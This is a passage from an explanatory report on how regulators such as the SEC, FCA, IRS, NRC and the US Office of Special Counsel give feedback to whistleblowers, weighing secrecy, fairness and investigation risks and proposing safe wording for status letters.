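- she has reasonable grounds to believe that a further disclosure would be in the public interest;
- she has told the regulator that she intends to go public; and
- she discloses no more than is necessary to inform the recipient.

Under the Act, a regulator's silence can allow a whistleblower to go to a journalist. If the brake engineer reported on 2 March to a regulator that the Act covers, the 90 days would end on 31 May. If she had heard nothing by then and had no other sign of action, she could notify the regulator and go to a journalist. If she had received a letter in late May describing a planned inspection, she would have reasonable grounds to believe that the regulator was acting, and she would have to wait. With a stock letter, it would be less clear whether she had those grounds.

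The notice requirement also gives the regulator a chance to correct a false impression before the story appears. The regulator could tell the engineer that inspectors are already at work and ask her not to alert the firm. If it still tells her nothing, it risks her lawfully disclosing a case it is investigating. When there is a substantial and imminent danger to health, safety or the environment, the Act drops the 90-day wait but still requires the earlier report and the notice.

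Other laws set different conditions. Under Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act, which covers federal public employees, the whistleblower must reasonably believe that the official response was inadequate, and the disclosure must not objectively be contrary to the public interest. A British worker who has already raised the concern with her employer or a regulator may disclose it more widely if doing so is reasonable in all the circumstances and not for personal gain. British law sets no fixed waiting period, which gives her more flexibility but makes it harder to know when she can safely speak.

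Legal protection may also fail in practice. *Clean as a whistle* criticises the federal Australian law for excluding all information from intelligence agencies, even when its release would do no harm. In June 2019, Australian police searched a journalist's home and a broadcaster's headquarters over stories based on leaked government information. A whistleblower who fears that police will find her name in a reporter's files may keep quiet even after 90 days have passed.

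Laws that protect public disclosure can also give employers a reason to listen. Bob Ansell, a compliance manager at the tobacco company Philip Morris, said he would "much rather people speak to me than a newspaper". His reaction is evidence of how one manager saw the incentive, but it doesn't show whether these laws lead to more public disclosures or more useful replies.

### Retaliation, distrust and urgency

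Retaliation can lead employees to continue a dispute they might otherwise have dropped. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite Rothschild and Miethe's interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers. Many had not thought of themselves as whistleblowers when they first told their managers about a problem, and they had expected the managers to correct it. Managers' attempts to discredit or punish them were a major reason they became determined to continue. When an employee has faced retaliation, a letter from the regulator would address only part of the problem.

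The advice-line records suggest that inaction can be enough to make people look for another way to raise their concern. Only 331 of the 868 callers mentioned how management had responded to them personally, such as with support, harassment or dismissal. Vandekerckhove and Phillips infer that most of the others rang because their report had so far achieved nothing. Some of these callers may have suffered retaliation that the adviser didn't record, and ringing an advice line is a much smaller step than ringing a newspaper. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that retaliation alone explains why people persist.

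In the Australian research, whistleblowers who reported outside their organisation suffered at least a third more repercussions than those who reported only inside it. It is often hard to tell whether the repercussions or the outside report came first. *Clean as a whistle* allows that employers may have punished whistleblowers for going outside, or that whistleblowers may have gone outside because their employers were already punishing them.

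The same difficulty affects the evidence on distrust. Donkin, Smith and Brown found that public employees scored an average of 3.41 on a scale of trust in their managers. Those who had reported only internally averaged 3.36, and those who had reported externally at some point averaged 2.76. Nearly everyone had first reported internally, so the researchers think most of the second group lost trust because of how managers handled that first report. A better response might have kept them from reporting externally.

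That explanation fits less well for the 80 people in the survey who had gone outside first, whose average was even lower, at 2.62. Managers could not have ignored a report they had not yet received, though they may have ignored earlier ones or punished the employee once they learned of the outside report. If these people distrusted their managers from the start, a promise of feedback on the next report would do little unless they had reason to believe it. A regulator might still reach them, because they did not necessarily distrust public authorities.

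Distrust doesn't always prevent a report. Among the famous whistleblowing cases they studied, Beri and Baker found 17 with enough evidence to judge whether the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act. In 12 of those, the whistleblower had doubted it but reported anyway. At least 87 per cent of the full sample appeared to have a moral motive, which may explain why many continued when they expected little.

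Urgency can lead someone to go public before an agency has had time to reply. A patient who receives a false test result may make a dangerous decision the same day, so a regulator's promise to write within three months is of limited use to an employee who knows the result is false. Even so, most people don't go to the press when there is danger. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe an experiment in which Israeli nurses considered an imagined case of possible harm to patients. The nurses said they were more willing to report inside the hospital than outside, and their willingness fell at each further step, but the experiment measured only their stated intentions. The advice-line study didn't code how serious each problem was, so it can't show whether people with more urgent concerns moved on faster.

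The Australian figures set a rough upper limit on how often silence alone could lead to public disclosure. If a third of whistleblowers receive no answer, and all of the 1 per cent who go to the media are among them, then about 3 in 100 unanswered whistleblowers go public. The share that silence could explain is lower if more than a third receive no answer, or if retaliation or urgency accounts for some of the disclosures. Even 3 per cent could matter to an agency that leaves 300 reports a year unanswered, because nine people would take their information to the media, possibly while its inspectors are still at work.

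## Why do agencies say so little, and which of their reasons hold?

Agencies have good reasons to withhold some details from whistleblowers at every stage of a case, but those reasons rarely justify saying nothing. An early leak could let a suspect destroy evidence, and a careless letter could expose the whistleblower. Agencies can guard against both risks and still tell whistleblowers that officials have read their reports, that their cases are open, and when they will hear more.

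### The SEC's policy

The SEC tells whistleblowers almost nothing. Before its present whistleblower programme began in 2011, it ran a smaller one that paid rewards for tips about insider trading. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the SEC's Bounty Program* (2010) reproduces the letter sent to applicants. Staff wrote that they could "neither affirm nor deny the existence of any investigation" until the SEC filed a public case. They explained that early disclosure might interfere with an investigation and that people not yet formally charged were entitled to privacy.

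The SEC still gives both reasons in its *Investor Bulletin SEC Investigations* and applies the policy to everybody, so an employee who risked her job to supply the evidence learns no more than a curious stranger who calls.

The company a whistleblower reported may learn more than she does. When SEC staff decide not to recommend action against a person or firm they have investigated, they typically send that party a termination letter. The SEC revised its enforcement manual in February 2026, and Davis Polk's *SEC Updates Its Enforcement Manual* (2026) says staff are now also encouraged to write to anyone who made "significant productions", meaning they handed over a lot of material. Morgan Lewis' *US Securities and Exchange Commission Announces Important Revisions to Enforcement Manual* (2026) says the change will help third parties who often have little idea of an investigation's status.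 Akin Gump's *Redline 2017 Version SEC Enforcement Manual and 2026 Version SEC Enforcement Manual* shows no separate category for whistleblowers. A whistleblower who supplied many documents might fit the new wording, but it doesn't guarantee her a letter.

Lawyers for whistleblowers object to this silence. Katz and Filoromo, writing in Bloomberg Law, called the system a "black box". They pointed to the online portal of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination complaints, as a way to give people basic information and a contact. Zuckerman, quoted in Bloomberg News' *SEC Payouts to Whistleblowers Plummet Despite Record Surge in Tips*, called more updates from enforcement staff an easy fix. David Colapinto said in *SEC needs to communicate better with whistleblowers, expert warns* that communication had improved since 2011, but he wanted it to improve further.

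These lawyers earn their living from whistleblowers' cases, but the SEC's own Office of Inspector General shared their concern. It warned in 2010 that the lack of status reports could discourage people from using the programme and from sending further useful information. It recommended that the SEC look for ways to tell applicants the status of their requests without releasing confidential information. The enforcement division agreed, but the SEC's current guidance still rules out such updates.

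### Warning the suspect

In 1980 the SEC began investigating suspicious trading in mining shares. After several inquiries from a lawyer for the brokerage Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc., an SEC employee told the firm that it was a subject of the investigation. The firm promptly sued to stop the investigation. At the court's request, the SEC held off enforcing its outstanding subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) while the suit was pending. An appeal court later ruled that the SEC must notify the "targets" of an investigation whenever it sent a subpoena to somebody else.

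The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien* (1984). It reasoned that suspects who knew who had been subpoenaed could destroy documents, intimidate witnesses or move money out of the government's reach. This is a strong argument for not telling suspects about an investigation, but it applies less well to whistleblowers, who normally want the investigation to succeed. A suspect could still learn something from an agency's letter to a whistleblower if she were careless with it, somebody else read it, or she were secretly helping him. A dishonest executive could also send an anonymous tip about his own firm to find out whether a regulator was already investigating it.

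The danger is greatest before investigators have secured the evidence. Later, the company often knows about the case anyway. Davis Polk notes that SEC staff should now consider writing to companies early to ask them to preserve documents. Staff also send Wells notices to people they may recommend charging, inviting them to respond. The SEC writes in its manual that recipients have typically known about the investigation "for some time".

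Once the firm knows about the investigation, the agency can usually tell the whistleblower that it has contacted the firm. It should still withhold the names of witnesses and its next steps, because a suspect may not know where the investigation is heading. Before the firm knows, the agency can tell her that the case is open, as long as it uses the same words in every open case.

### Exposing the reporter

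A letter could expose a whistleblower if a colleague saw it on her desk or a work computer. This danger continues after the case ends, since an employer can retaliate at any time. But it is mainly a reason for the agency to be careful about how it writes. The whistleblower can choose a private address or a secure mailbox, or ask the agency not to write at all.

An agency's questions to the firm are often more likely to expose a whistleblower than its letters to her. The FCA has to obtain information without revealing who she is, or even that a whistleblower prompted its inquiry. It finds this especially hard when she still works at the firm or is involved in the business it is examining, so it sometimes uses what it calls "indirect" strategies. For instance, a regulator might request records from several departments when it needs them from only one.

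The FCA also describes a case in which a whistleblower alleged that a small firm had mis-sold loans. Supervisors checked the firm's website, found contradictory information about the cost of borrowing, and told the firm to correct it. Any visitor to the website could have noticed the contradiction, so the instruction did not have to reveal that an insider had reported the firm.

An indirect inquiry also hides the agency's work from the whistleblower. If the transport regulator asks the brake manufacturer for five years of records on every product, the engineer may not recognise this as a response to her report. The better the regulator disguises the inquiry to protect her, the more she needs a message to know that it hasn't ignored her.

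Judge Kennedy and four colleagues dissented when the appeal court refused to reconsider its ruling in *Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. They warned that employees who feared reprisals would be less willing to cooperate if the SEC had to notify suspects. That is a reason to keep information from the employer, but it gives little support to withholding it from the employee.

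### Fairness to people not proven guilty

Someone who has done nothing wrong can lose business or a job because others hear that a regulator is investigating them. The SEC says its secrecy protects people who may face "unfounded charges" and those against whom it decides no action is needed. This reason holds until charges become public, or permanently if no charges follow.

However, the whistleblower already knows whom she accused and of what. A letter would add official confirmation that the agency took her accusation seriously, and she might present that to others as proof of guilt. The agency can limit the harm to the accused by describing its own decisions without judging anyone's conduct.

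In its termination letters, the SEC warns recipients that ending an investigation does not clear them, and means only that staff have finished and have recommended no action at that time. An agency could use similar wording to tell a whistleblower that closing the case does not mean her report was false or that the person she accused is guilty.

### Statutory secrecy

Some laws make it illegal to disclose what an agency has learned, even after a case closes. Section 348 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act protects information that the FCA receives from firms, and US tax law restricts what officials can reveal about taxpayers. An agency under such a law has to check each letter to a whistleblower against it. But the law may still let the agency describe its own decisions, as section 348 does.

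It can also be hard to tell a legal ban from an agency's own policy. The SEC says in its guidance that it "cannot disclose" whether an investigation exists. But the US Supreme Court traced the secrecy of formal investigations to the SEC's own rule, which lets the SEC make exceptions. The Court also said that its ruling did not prevent the SEC from telling even a suspect about a subpoena. Other laws may protect particular information, but much of the SEC's silence towards whistleblowers seems to be by choice. The FCA's change of view after its survey shows that an agency can say more without a new law.

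### Protecting a later court case

Anything an agency writes to a whistleblower may later reach the defence. The SEC warns that in court or administrative proceedings it may have to produce documents that reveal a whistleblower's identity. If an official had written to the engineer that the evidence looked weak, the firm's lawyers could quote the letter. If he had told her what another witness said, they could argue that it had influenced her testimony, particularly if she stood to receive a reward.

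Officials therefore need to be careful about what they tell the whistleblower from the first letter, and most careful between the decision to bring charges and the final appeal. They should not comment on the strength of the evidence or pass on what other witnesses have said. They can still tell her what stage the case has reached and the date when they will next write, and once charges are public, they can send her the published documents.

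### The agency's own interests

Writing to whistleblowers takes time. Suppose the FCA had contact details for 68 per cent of the cases it closed in 2025/26, the same share as for that year's new reports. It would have roughly 850 letters to write. At half an hour each, they would take about 425 hours, or 11 weeks of one person's work. Legal checks and complicated cases would add to that.

Agencies also spend staff time when they say little, because whistleblowers call to ask about their complaints. In a letter to Senator Grassley, the SEC reported that its whistleblower office had returned more than 3,500 calls in the 2023 financial year. Callers often wanted to know how to submit a tip, but some were asking about the status of a complaint. SEC staff also already do part of the work of writing closure letters, since they must write a short memorandum on what they did and why they are closing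 an investigation before they close it. For the many tips that never become investigations, a sentence or two of reasons could be enough.

Agencies may also want to avoid arguments about their decisions. This is a fair concern when a whistleblower keeps writing without new evidence, and an agency can respond by explaining how to complain and what evidence would reopen the case. But silence can also hide poor work. The SEC Office of Inspector General examined nine reward applications that the SEC had neither approved nor denied. The office that forwarded them to enforcement staff had no records readily available showing what happened to them, and for two applications the auditors could not obtain specific information on how staff had handled them. If staff had been required to explain their decisions, they would have had to record them first.

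Outsiders find such failures hard to spot. *Going Darker*, a law review essay, argues that the information the SEC discloses about its whistleblower programme is often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Avoiding scrutiny is a poor reason for an agency to withhold feedback, because feedback is partly meant to allow scrutiny.

Another risk is that a whistleblower will pass the reply on to a colleague or a journalist. An agency can't reliably prevent this, so it should write every letter on the assumption that the suspect will read it. It will have to leave out a good deal of detail, but it can still reply.

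### Has feedback ever damaged an investigation?

There appears to be no published case in which feedback to a whistleblower damaged an investigation. The SEC gives no example when it explains its policy to whistleblowers, and there is none in its Inspector General's finding on communication or in the FCA's account of its difficulties with feedback. In the O'Brien case, the SEC had to hold off enforcing subpoenas, but its staff had spoken to a suspect, not a whistleblower. The firm had also received a subpoena itself, so it would have known about the investigation anyway.

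This lack of examples is weak evidence that feedback is safe. Agencies that tell whistleblowers almost nothing give them little to leak. An agency that loses evidence may never find out who warned the suspect, and if it does, it may not report it publicly. The argument about destroyed evidence is plausible enough to justify caution before a raid or an unannounced inspection, but much less convincing as a reason to withhold a closure letter years later.

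### Why selective replies give investigations away

If an agency tries to be helpful by telling people as soon as it rejects their reports, and says nothing about the others, anyone who knows this will realise that silence means a report is still open.

Figures from the SEC show how much such a practice could reveal. Its Inspector General reviewed a sample of tips and found that staff had marked 69 per cent for no further action, a decision that took them 31 days, according to The Wallace Law Firm (2013). If the SEC had written only to the people whose tips it rejected, the other 31 per cent would have known, once all the letters had gone out, that the SEC had not dropped their tips. They could have included a suspect who had sent a tip about his own firm.

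The FCA risks a milder version of this problem, because it aims to send rejections early but does not normally disclose that action is continuing. If rejections usually arrive within two months, someone who has heard nothing after four may guess that the FCA is acting.

Agencies that answer requests for government records have faced the same difficulty. The Office of Government Information Services (2024), part of the US National Archives, traces their solution to a journalist's request about a secret project involving a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer. The CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that the information existed. In a letter quoted by the court in *Greenspan vs USA* (2025), the FBI explains that this is a standard response and "should not be taken to mean that records do, or do not, exist". US Postal Service guidance allows staff to give such an answer without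 searching for records, so the answer can't depend on what a search would find.

A whistleblower needs more than that, but the agency can apply the same principle. It should send the same status update, on the same schedule, in every open case where the suspect may not know of an investigation. Open cases must include tips that are not yet under investigation. Suppose the agency is investigating 10 of the 31 surviving tips and is still assessing the other 21 or waiting for information. If all 31 people receive the same letter, each can infer only that there is about a one in three chance that their tip is being investigated.

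That is still more than the one in ten chance that each of the 100 tips had at the start. The agency accepts this small leak so that it can tell 69 people their cases are over. It could reduce the leak by holding rejections until a fixed date, but those people would wait longer to hear.

Some agencies are less cautious. San Francisco's *Whistleblower report status* page lets people use a tracking number to see whether their report is new, under investigation or awaiting a manager's final review. The label "under investigation" is less precise than it sounds, because it can also mean that the city has referred the report to another department. But a whistleblower can still tell whether an investigation has begun, and so could a suspect who had filed a report himself.

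### A tip from a team of six

Suppose the engineer at the brake manufacturer belongs to a test team of six, and the regulator plans an unannounced visit on 9 June. The regulator has to send her an update in late May. If it told her about the visit, as in the earlier example, a leak could ruin the inspection.

The regulator should also assume that the engineer's managers could see a copy of the letter with her name removed. If they learn only that somebody in the team reported the tests, they have six suspects, or four once they rule out the two who recorded the false values. If the letter also mentions a test on 14 February, when only two of those four were at work, they have two suspects.

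This reply reveals too much:

> We have studied your account of the brake test on 14 February. Two members of your team appear to have entered false results. Inspectors will visit the plant on 9 June to copy the original files.

The date of the test makes the engineer easier to identify. The second sentence presents two people as guilty before they have had a chance to answer, and a defence lawyer could use it to argue that the regulator had prejudged the case. The third would let anyone who wants to destroy the files know how long they have to do it.

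An official worried about these dangers might write this instead:

> Thank you for contacting us. We take every report seriously and will take whatever action we consider appropriate.

The letter is safe to send, but the regulator could have sent it without opening the report. The engineer still can't tell whether anyone has read her evidence or how long to wait before she asks again.

A useful and safe reply could read:

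> An official has read report 4471, and the case is open. We keep a case open while we assess it, wait for information, consult another body or investigate. To protect everyone involved, we do not tell anyone which of these applies. We will write again by 31 August, even if the case is still open. If you learn of an immediate danger or suffer retaliation, please call us. Please do not search for more evidence on our behalf.

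The reference number lets the engineer identify her report without mentioning the firm or the test. She can see from the explanation of "open" why she can't learn more, and the regulator can use the same words whether or not it plans an inspection. The promised date gives her a reason to wait and grounds to complain if nothing arrives. The last request protects her, because colleagues might notice if she started copying files. The regulator must read each report before it sends this letter, so it can't use the letter to hide a backlog of unread reports.

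The engineer still doesn't know whether inspectors are coming, which may frustrate her. A European authority would face a further difficulty, because under recital 66 of the EU Directive it should tell reporters when it launches an investigation. It could wait until the firm knows about the investigation, if the feedback deadline allows. After the visit on 9 June, the regulator could tell the engineer that it has obtained records from the firm, as long as its inspectors asked for enough material to hide which test prompted the visit.

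### What an agency can say at each stage

The table below is a proposal based on these arguments, not an existing agency's rule. Stricter secrecy laws would override it, and an agency should say less where even a general statement could identify the reporter.

| Stage of the case | What the reporter can safely be told | What the agency should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Report received | The report has arrived, its reference number, the date of the next message and how much feedback to expect | Any opinion on the allegation |
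| Case open, suspect may not know of an investigation | An official has read the report, the case is open and when the agency will write again, in the same words for every such case | Whether there is an investigation, and any planned visit |
| Suspect knows of the investigation | The agency has contacted the firm | Witnesses, evidence and next steps |
| Public charges or court case | Published documents, hearing dates and how to apply for any reward | Views on the evidence and what other witnesses have said |
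| Closed without action | What officials did in general terms, why they closed the case, that closure doesn't prove the report false, and how to send new evidence | Confidential records, and any sign of a related investigation that is still secret |
| Closed after private action | That the agency acted and, where the law allows, what kind of change it required | Protected business information and penalties for named individuals |
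| Closed after public action | The published outcome and, through a private channel, whether her report helped | Her role, in anything that other people can read |

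## How have some agencies found ways to say more?

Three US bodies tell whistleblowers more than the SEC does. Congress changed the tax secrecy law to let the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tell whistleblowers when it refers their information for audit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, follows a written procedure for answering each safety concern in a report. The Office of Special Counsel, which receives federal employees' disclosures, must normally show whistleblowers the accused agency's report and let them comment on it. The IRS and the NRC publish figures on how their arrangements work, but the figures don't show whether fuller replies have led to more or better reports.

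### Tax secrecy and three notices

Section 6103 of the US tax code makes tax returns and related information confidential unless an exception applies, according to *The Whistleblower law*, an official IRS summary. Even whether the IRS is auditing somebody is confidential. A bookkeeper who reported that her employer was hiding income could therefore wait years without learning whether anyone had looked into it. Such whistleblowers often heard little or nothing from the IRS, according to *New law provides protections for tax whistleblowers and better communication with IRS* (2019), an article by whistleblower advocates in Whistleblower Network News.

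The wait is long because the IRS pays rewards only after the taxpayer has run out of appeals and can no longer claim a refund. In larger cases, it generally pays 15 to 30 per cent of what it collects.

Under regulations it finalized in 2011, the IRS could already share tax information with a whistleblower who signed a written contract with it, despite the secrecy rule. In 2015 the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, proposed twice-yearly updates for whistleblowers who signed a confidentiality agreement. The updates would have covered whether the claim had led to an audit, whether the audit was over and whether the IRS had collected any money. The IRS replied that the idea depended on a companion proposal to make people who signed subject to the tax code's penalties for leaks.

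Congress settled the matter in the Taxpayer First Act of July 2019, which added an exception to section 6103 and created three kinds of notice. The table's figures come from the IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025), except for the previous year's on-time rates, which come from Eaton's *FY 2024 at the IRS Whistleblower Office*, written for an association that supports whistleblowers. The fiscal year ends in September.

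| Notice | When it is due | Sent in 2024 | On time in 2023 | On time in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS has referred the information for audit | Within 60 days of the referral | 1,942 | 87% | 94% |
| The taxpayer has made a related payment | Within 60 days of the payment | 1,457 | 80% | 70% |
| Status and stage of the case | After a written request; the IRS aims for 90 days | 2,247 | 100% | 95% |

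In 2024, about 440 of the payment notices were late. The office checks for payments once a month, so up to half of the 60 days can pass before it learns of a payment.

The notices describe progress and leave out findings. The IRS warns on its website that a referral notice does not necessarily mean an audit has begun. It can also refuse to give a status update that would seriously impair tax administration. Thomson Reuters' *IRS whistleblower notifications under Taxpayer First Act* describes these updates as optional for the IRS, while the IRS Whistleblower Office writes that the law generally requires them. Many updates may also change little from year to year, since about 13,000 of the 31,852 claims open in September 2024 were waiting for the IRS to finish with a related claim.

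A whistleblower who receives these notices must keep them confidential. The 2019 Act extended the tax code's confidentiality rule to people who receive information this way, and a wilful leak is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The bookkeeper may still talk about what she saw at work, but she risks prosecution if she tells a journalist that the IRS has referred her employer for audit. The rule protects the audit and the employer, but it also prevents her from using a notice as public evidence that the IRS has let a case stall.

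The rules are looser when the IRS decides on a reward. The whistleblower can then inspect the file on her claim, and she may see more of it if she appeals to the Tax Court. According to the IRS Whistleblower Office, no law forbids her from passing on what she reads in the file about the taxpayer, who typically doesn't know she may see it. A Tax Court decision in 2022 allowed whistleblowers in certain appeals to see much more than the IRS had previously disclosed. The court typically orders them not to use the information elsewhere, but the office reports that some have broken these orders.

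These breaches show that whistleblowers sometimes misuse confidential information. However, the breaches involved tax records that the IRS disclosed during disputes over rewards, usually after it had finished its work on the taxpayer. The annual report describes no leaks of the three notices.

The IRS's records would limit what it could tell whistleblowers even without the secrecy rule. TIGTA (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, looked at audits that ended with large refunds to taxpayers whom whistleblowers had reported. The data were too limited for it to determine whether the whistleblowers' claims had prompted those audits or how much their information had affected the results.

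### A nuclear regulator's answer to each concern

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out its procedure in a directive to its own staff, *Management of Allegations* (2024), so it needed no change in the law. A separate law, section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, protects nuclear workers from retaliation.

Suppose the brake engineer works at a nuclear plant instead. She reports that colleagues recorded a pass for a valve that had failed its test, that a supervisor told them to do it, and that the valve might not close in an emergency. The NRC treats these as three concerns within one allegation, and it can't ignore any of them for being too minor.

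Whoever receives her report should pass it to an allegation coordinator within five days. A review board normally meets within 30 days, or as soon as possible if the danger looks urgent. A senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other official sit on the board, which judges how much each concern matters for safety and assigns the work.

The engineer should also receive an acknowledgement letter within 30 days. This is slower than the seven days EU law allows, but the letter restates her concerns, so she can correct a misunderstanding before inspectors spend weeks checking the wrong valve. It also explains when the NRC might have to reveal her identity and whether it is considering asking the plant for information.

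While the review continues, she should get a status letter at least every 180 days. About the alleged falsification, she learns only that the review is in progress. When the review ends, the closure letter gives the facts, the NRC's evaluation and its conclusion on each concern. In it, the NRC might confirm that the test record was false, report that it found no evidence of an instruction from the supervisor, and explain why the valve would still have closed. Staff can't close the allegation until they have dealt with all three concerns and sent the letter.

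Staff also have to distinguish false claims from true ones that don't reveal a safety problem or a violation. If the engineer's claim is of the second kind, staff should acknowledge in the letter that her information was correct and explain why the NRC found no violation. Learning that her facts were right could affect whether she reports again.

The engineer can object if she thinks the answer is wrong or incomplete. Staff compare her objection with the closure letter, the review board meets again, and the NRC normally replies within 30 days. The objection goes back to the office that closed the case, so it isn't an independent appeal, but a senior manager has to consider it. An earlier NRC directive already included the commissioners' instructions on how staff should handle replies after closure.

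The NRC often asks the plant to look into an allegation, which may alarm the person who made it. The NRC reasons that the plant is responsible for safety and has immediate access to the equipment and records. Before asking, staff must make all reasonable efforts to tell the whistleblower. They generally avoid such a request if it could expose her or damage an investigation, or if it would go to the managers she has accused. An urgent safety problem can override these limits. Staff must independently verify parts of the plant's answer, and the closure letter should describe the plant's response and the staff's evaluation of it.

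The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, a source outside the NRC, confirms that the agency sends known sources a letter on the scope and findings of its investigation. POGO, an American watchdog group, criticised an interim version of the guidance for paying too little attention to keeping whistleblowers informed during an investigation. It wanted staff to involve them throughout, as the lawyer Billie Garde had urged, rather than mainly at the beginning and end. Under the 2024 directive, the review board can order extra feedback, and staff should make every effort to grant interview requests, but a whistleblower who doesn't ask could still go half a year between letters.

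### What the nuclear regulator holds back

The NRC protects its sources partly by limiting what it tells the plant. Its inspection reports discuss the faulty valve without mentioning that anyone reported it, and staff need a senior official's approval before they tell the plant that an inspection relates to an allegation. The NRC neither confirms nor denies to the plant or the public that a particular person has come forward.

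The NRC explains the limits of this protection to the engineer at the start. If she complains that the plant punished her for speaking up, the NRC will reveal her name to her employer, because it can't investigate the complaint otherwise. It can also name her if a court order or a wrongdoing investigation requires it.

For reports about security, such as a gap in guard patrols, the NRC decides how much to write by assuming the report is true and considering what an attacker could do with its reply.

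| Security concern, if true | What the closure letter contains |
|---|---|
| A weakness that other plants may share | The concern, with no details of the evaluation or conclusion |
| A more serious failing at one plant | The concern and limited information on the evaluation and conclusions |
| A minor failing | The concern, what staff did and their conclusion, but not the measures that now cover the gap |

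In the last two cases, current members of a plant's security force who normally have access to such information can sometimes learn more in person. But a whistleblower who reports the most dangerous type of weakness learns the least. The agency warns her of this in the acknowledgement letter, so she has less reason to read a short reply as neglect.

Penalties also delay the NRC's answer to the whistleblower. When the NRC is preparing to act against a plant, it normally tells the plant the result of the investigation first, though it can tell the whistleblower before the penalty is final. If prosecutors accept the case, the NRC generally waits for them to finish before it closes the matter with the whistleblower.

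Reviewers have checked whether some regulators with similar duties carry them out. The NRC has handed supervision of certain radioactive materials to 39 states. In 2024, review teams from the NRC and the states examined 85 of the 182 allegations that 13 of these states had received, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. They found that the states responded promptly and generally told people who raised concerns the outcome if their identities were known. The case files are evidence that the letters were sent, but the reviewers did not report what the recipients thought of them.

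### Letting the whistleblower answer the agency

The Office of Special Counsel lets the whistleblower comment before a case closes. Under section 1213 of title 5 of the US Code, the Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether a disclosure is substantially likely to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, such as lawbreaking, gross waste or a specific danger to public safety. If so, the head of the accused agency must investigate and report back within 60 days, unless the Special Counsel agrees to more time.

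The agency head must sign the report. It must describe how the agency investigated, summarise the evidence, list any apparent violations and set out what the agency has done or plans to do. The whistleblower receives a copy and has 15 days to comment. The Special Counsel then judges whether the findings appear reasonable and sends the report, with the whistleblower's comments and its own, to the President and the relevant committees of Congress. It also places reports on non-criminal matters in a public file.

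Suppose the engineer works for a federal transport agency and, according to the report, investigators checked the brake tests from March and found nothing wrong. She can point out that the false results were from February. A closure letter from the FCA would not give her that opportunity before the decision.

The Special Counsel needs the whistleblower's consent to reveal her identity, unless there is an imminent danger to public health or safety or an imminent crime. If the agency finds evidence of a crime and refers it to the Attorney General, the whistleblower doesn't receive the report, for much the same reason that the NRC waits for prosecutors. Intelligence information that the law bars her from disclosing goes to the National Security Advisor and the congressional intelligence committees instead.

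Only a small minority of disclosures lead to a report of this kind. When the Special Counsel doesn't pass a federal employee's disclosure to the agency, it must tell her why and which other offices she could try. She then has an explanation, but no agency report to comment on.

The other weakness is that the accused agency investigates itself. In 2014 the Special Counsel, Carolyn Lerner, wrote to President Obama about the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. A psychiatrist had reported neglect at a mental health facility in Brockton, Massachusetts. The department's investigators confirmed that one patient had waited about eight years for a comprehensive psychiatric evaluation, but denied that the neglect had affected patients' care. Lerner criticised the department for repeatedly using this "harmless error" defence. She could challenge the conclusion before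 the President and Congress, but she couldn't order the department to change it. Knowing what the agency found may make a whistleblower angrier in a case like this.

### Replying to people who give no name

An agency can reply to an anonymous reporter through a two-way mailbox, which stores messages until she collects them. She submits her report through a website, which gives her a random code. She can later use the code to read and answer the agency's messages without giving a name or an email address. In 2017 the European Commission introduced an encrypted system that allows this kind of exchange for tips about cartels and other breaches of competition law.

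Investigators can also use the mailbox to ask an anonymous engineer for the batch numbers of the brakes. But the mailbox can't protect her if she logs in from a computer her employer monitors or writes something only she could know. If she loses the code, she usually loses access to the conversation. The agency should also be as careful about what it writes there as it would be in a letter.

The benefit of a mailbox depends on how many people return to it. In 2025/26 about a third of the FCA's 1,375 reports, or roughly 440, came without contact details. If the FCA had offered all of these people a mailbox and 30 per cent (an invented figure) had returned, about 130 would have read a reply they could not otherwise receive. An agency can count returning users without knowing who they are. It should count separately those who return before there is anything to read, because they have received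 no feedback. Promising a date for the next message would spare people from logging in repeatedly and reduce the risk that somebody notices.

The NRC has a simpler version for telephone callers. Someone who won't give a name can ring back for an update and prove that she made the original report by giving an agreed code phrase or a detail only she would know. The NRC also records an anonymous caller's number if it appears on the display, tells her it has done so, and asks whether it may ring her in the rare case that it needs more information to protect public safety. Having the number might save lives in an emergency, but recording it could alarm a frightened caller. Under the directive, staff are to report any sign that the practice is harming the programme.

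The IRS, by contrast, doesn't pay rewards to anonymous claimants. Anyone seeking a reward must sign the claim under penalty of perjury. In 2024 the agency moved 152 anonymous claims to a separate process for general tips. Requiring a signature makes it harder for a suspect to file a claim against himself to see whether a referral notice arrives.

### Detail, speed, cost and risk

| | IRS | NRC | Office of Special Counsel |
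|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Stage of the case, without findings | Conclusion and reasons for each concern | The accused agency's account of its evidence, findings and plans |
| Speed | Within 60 days of a referral or payment, but the whole case often takes years | Acknowledgement in about 30 days, status letters every 180 days, conclusions at the end | 45 days to decide on a referral, then 60 days or more for the report |
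| Work for staff | A short notice at fixed points | A board meeting and an individual letter | An investigation, a signed report and an outside review |
| Main risk | The whistleblower reveals an audit | The plant guesses who reported, or an attacker learns of a weakness | Managers recognise the whistleblower from a public report |

The IRS notices take the least work to produce. If each took half an hour, the 5,646 sent in 2024 would have needed about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. The office had 84 staff by then, up from 49, partly because it took over a team from elsewhere in the IRS. Most of its work is assessing claims and rewards.

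An NRC closure letter takes much longer because officials must reach a conclusion on every concern. The NRC can manage this partly because it received only 261 allegations in 2024, most with one to three concerns. If the board meetings and letters took 20 hours per allegation, they would occupy about three full-time staff, and the same service for the FCA's 1,375 reports would need about 15. Neither estimate includes the inspections, which a regulator must carry out whether or not it writes to anyone. The Office of Special Counsel's process would be hard to extend to thousands of reports because every referral leads to an investigation by another agency.

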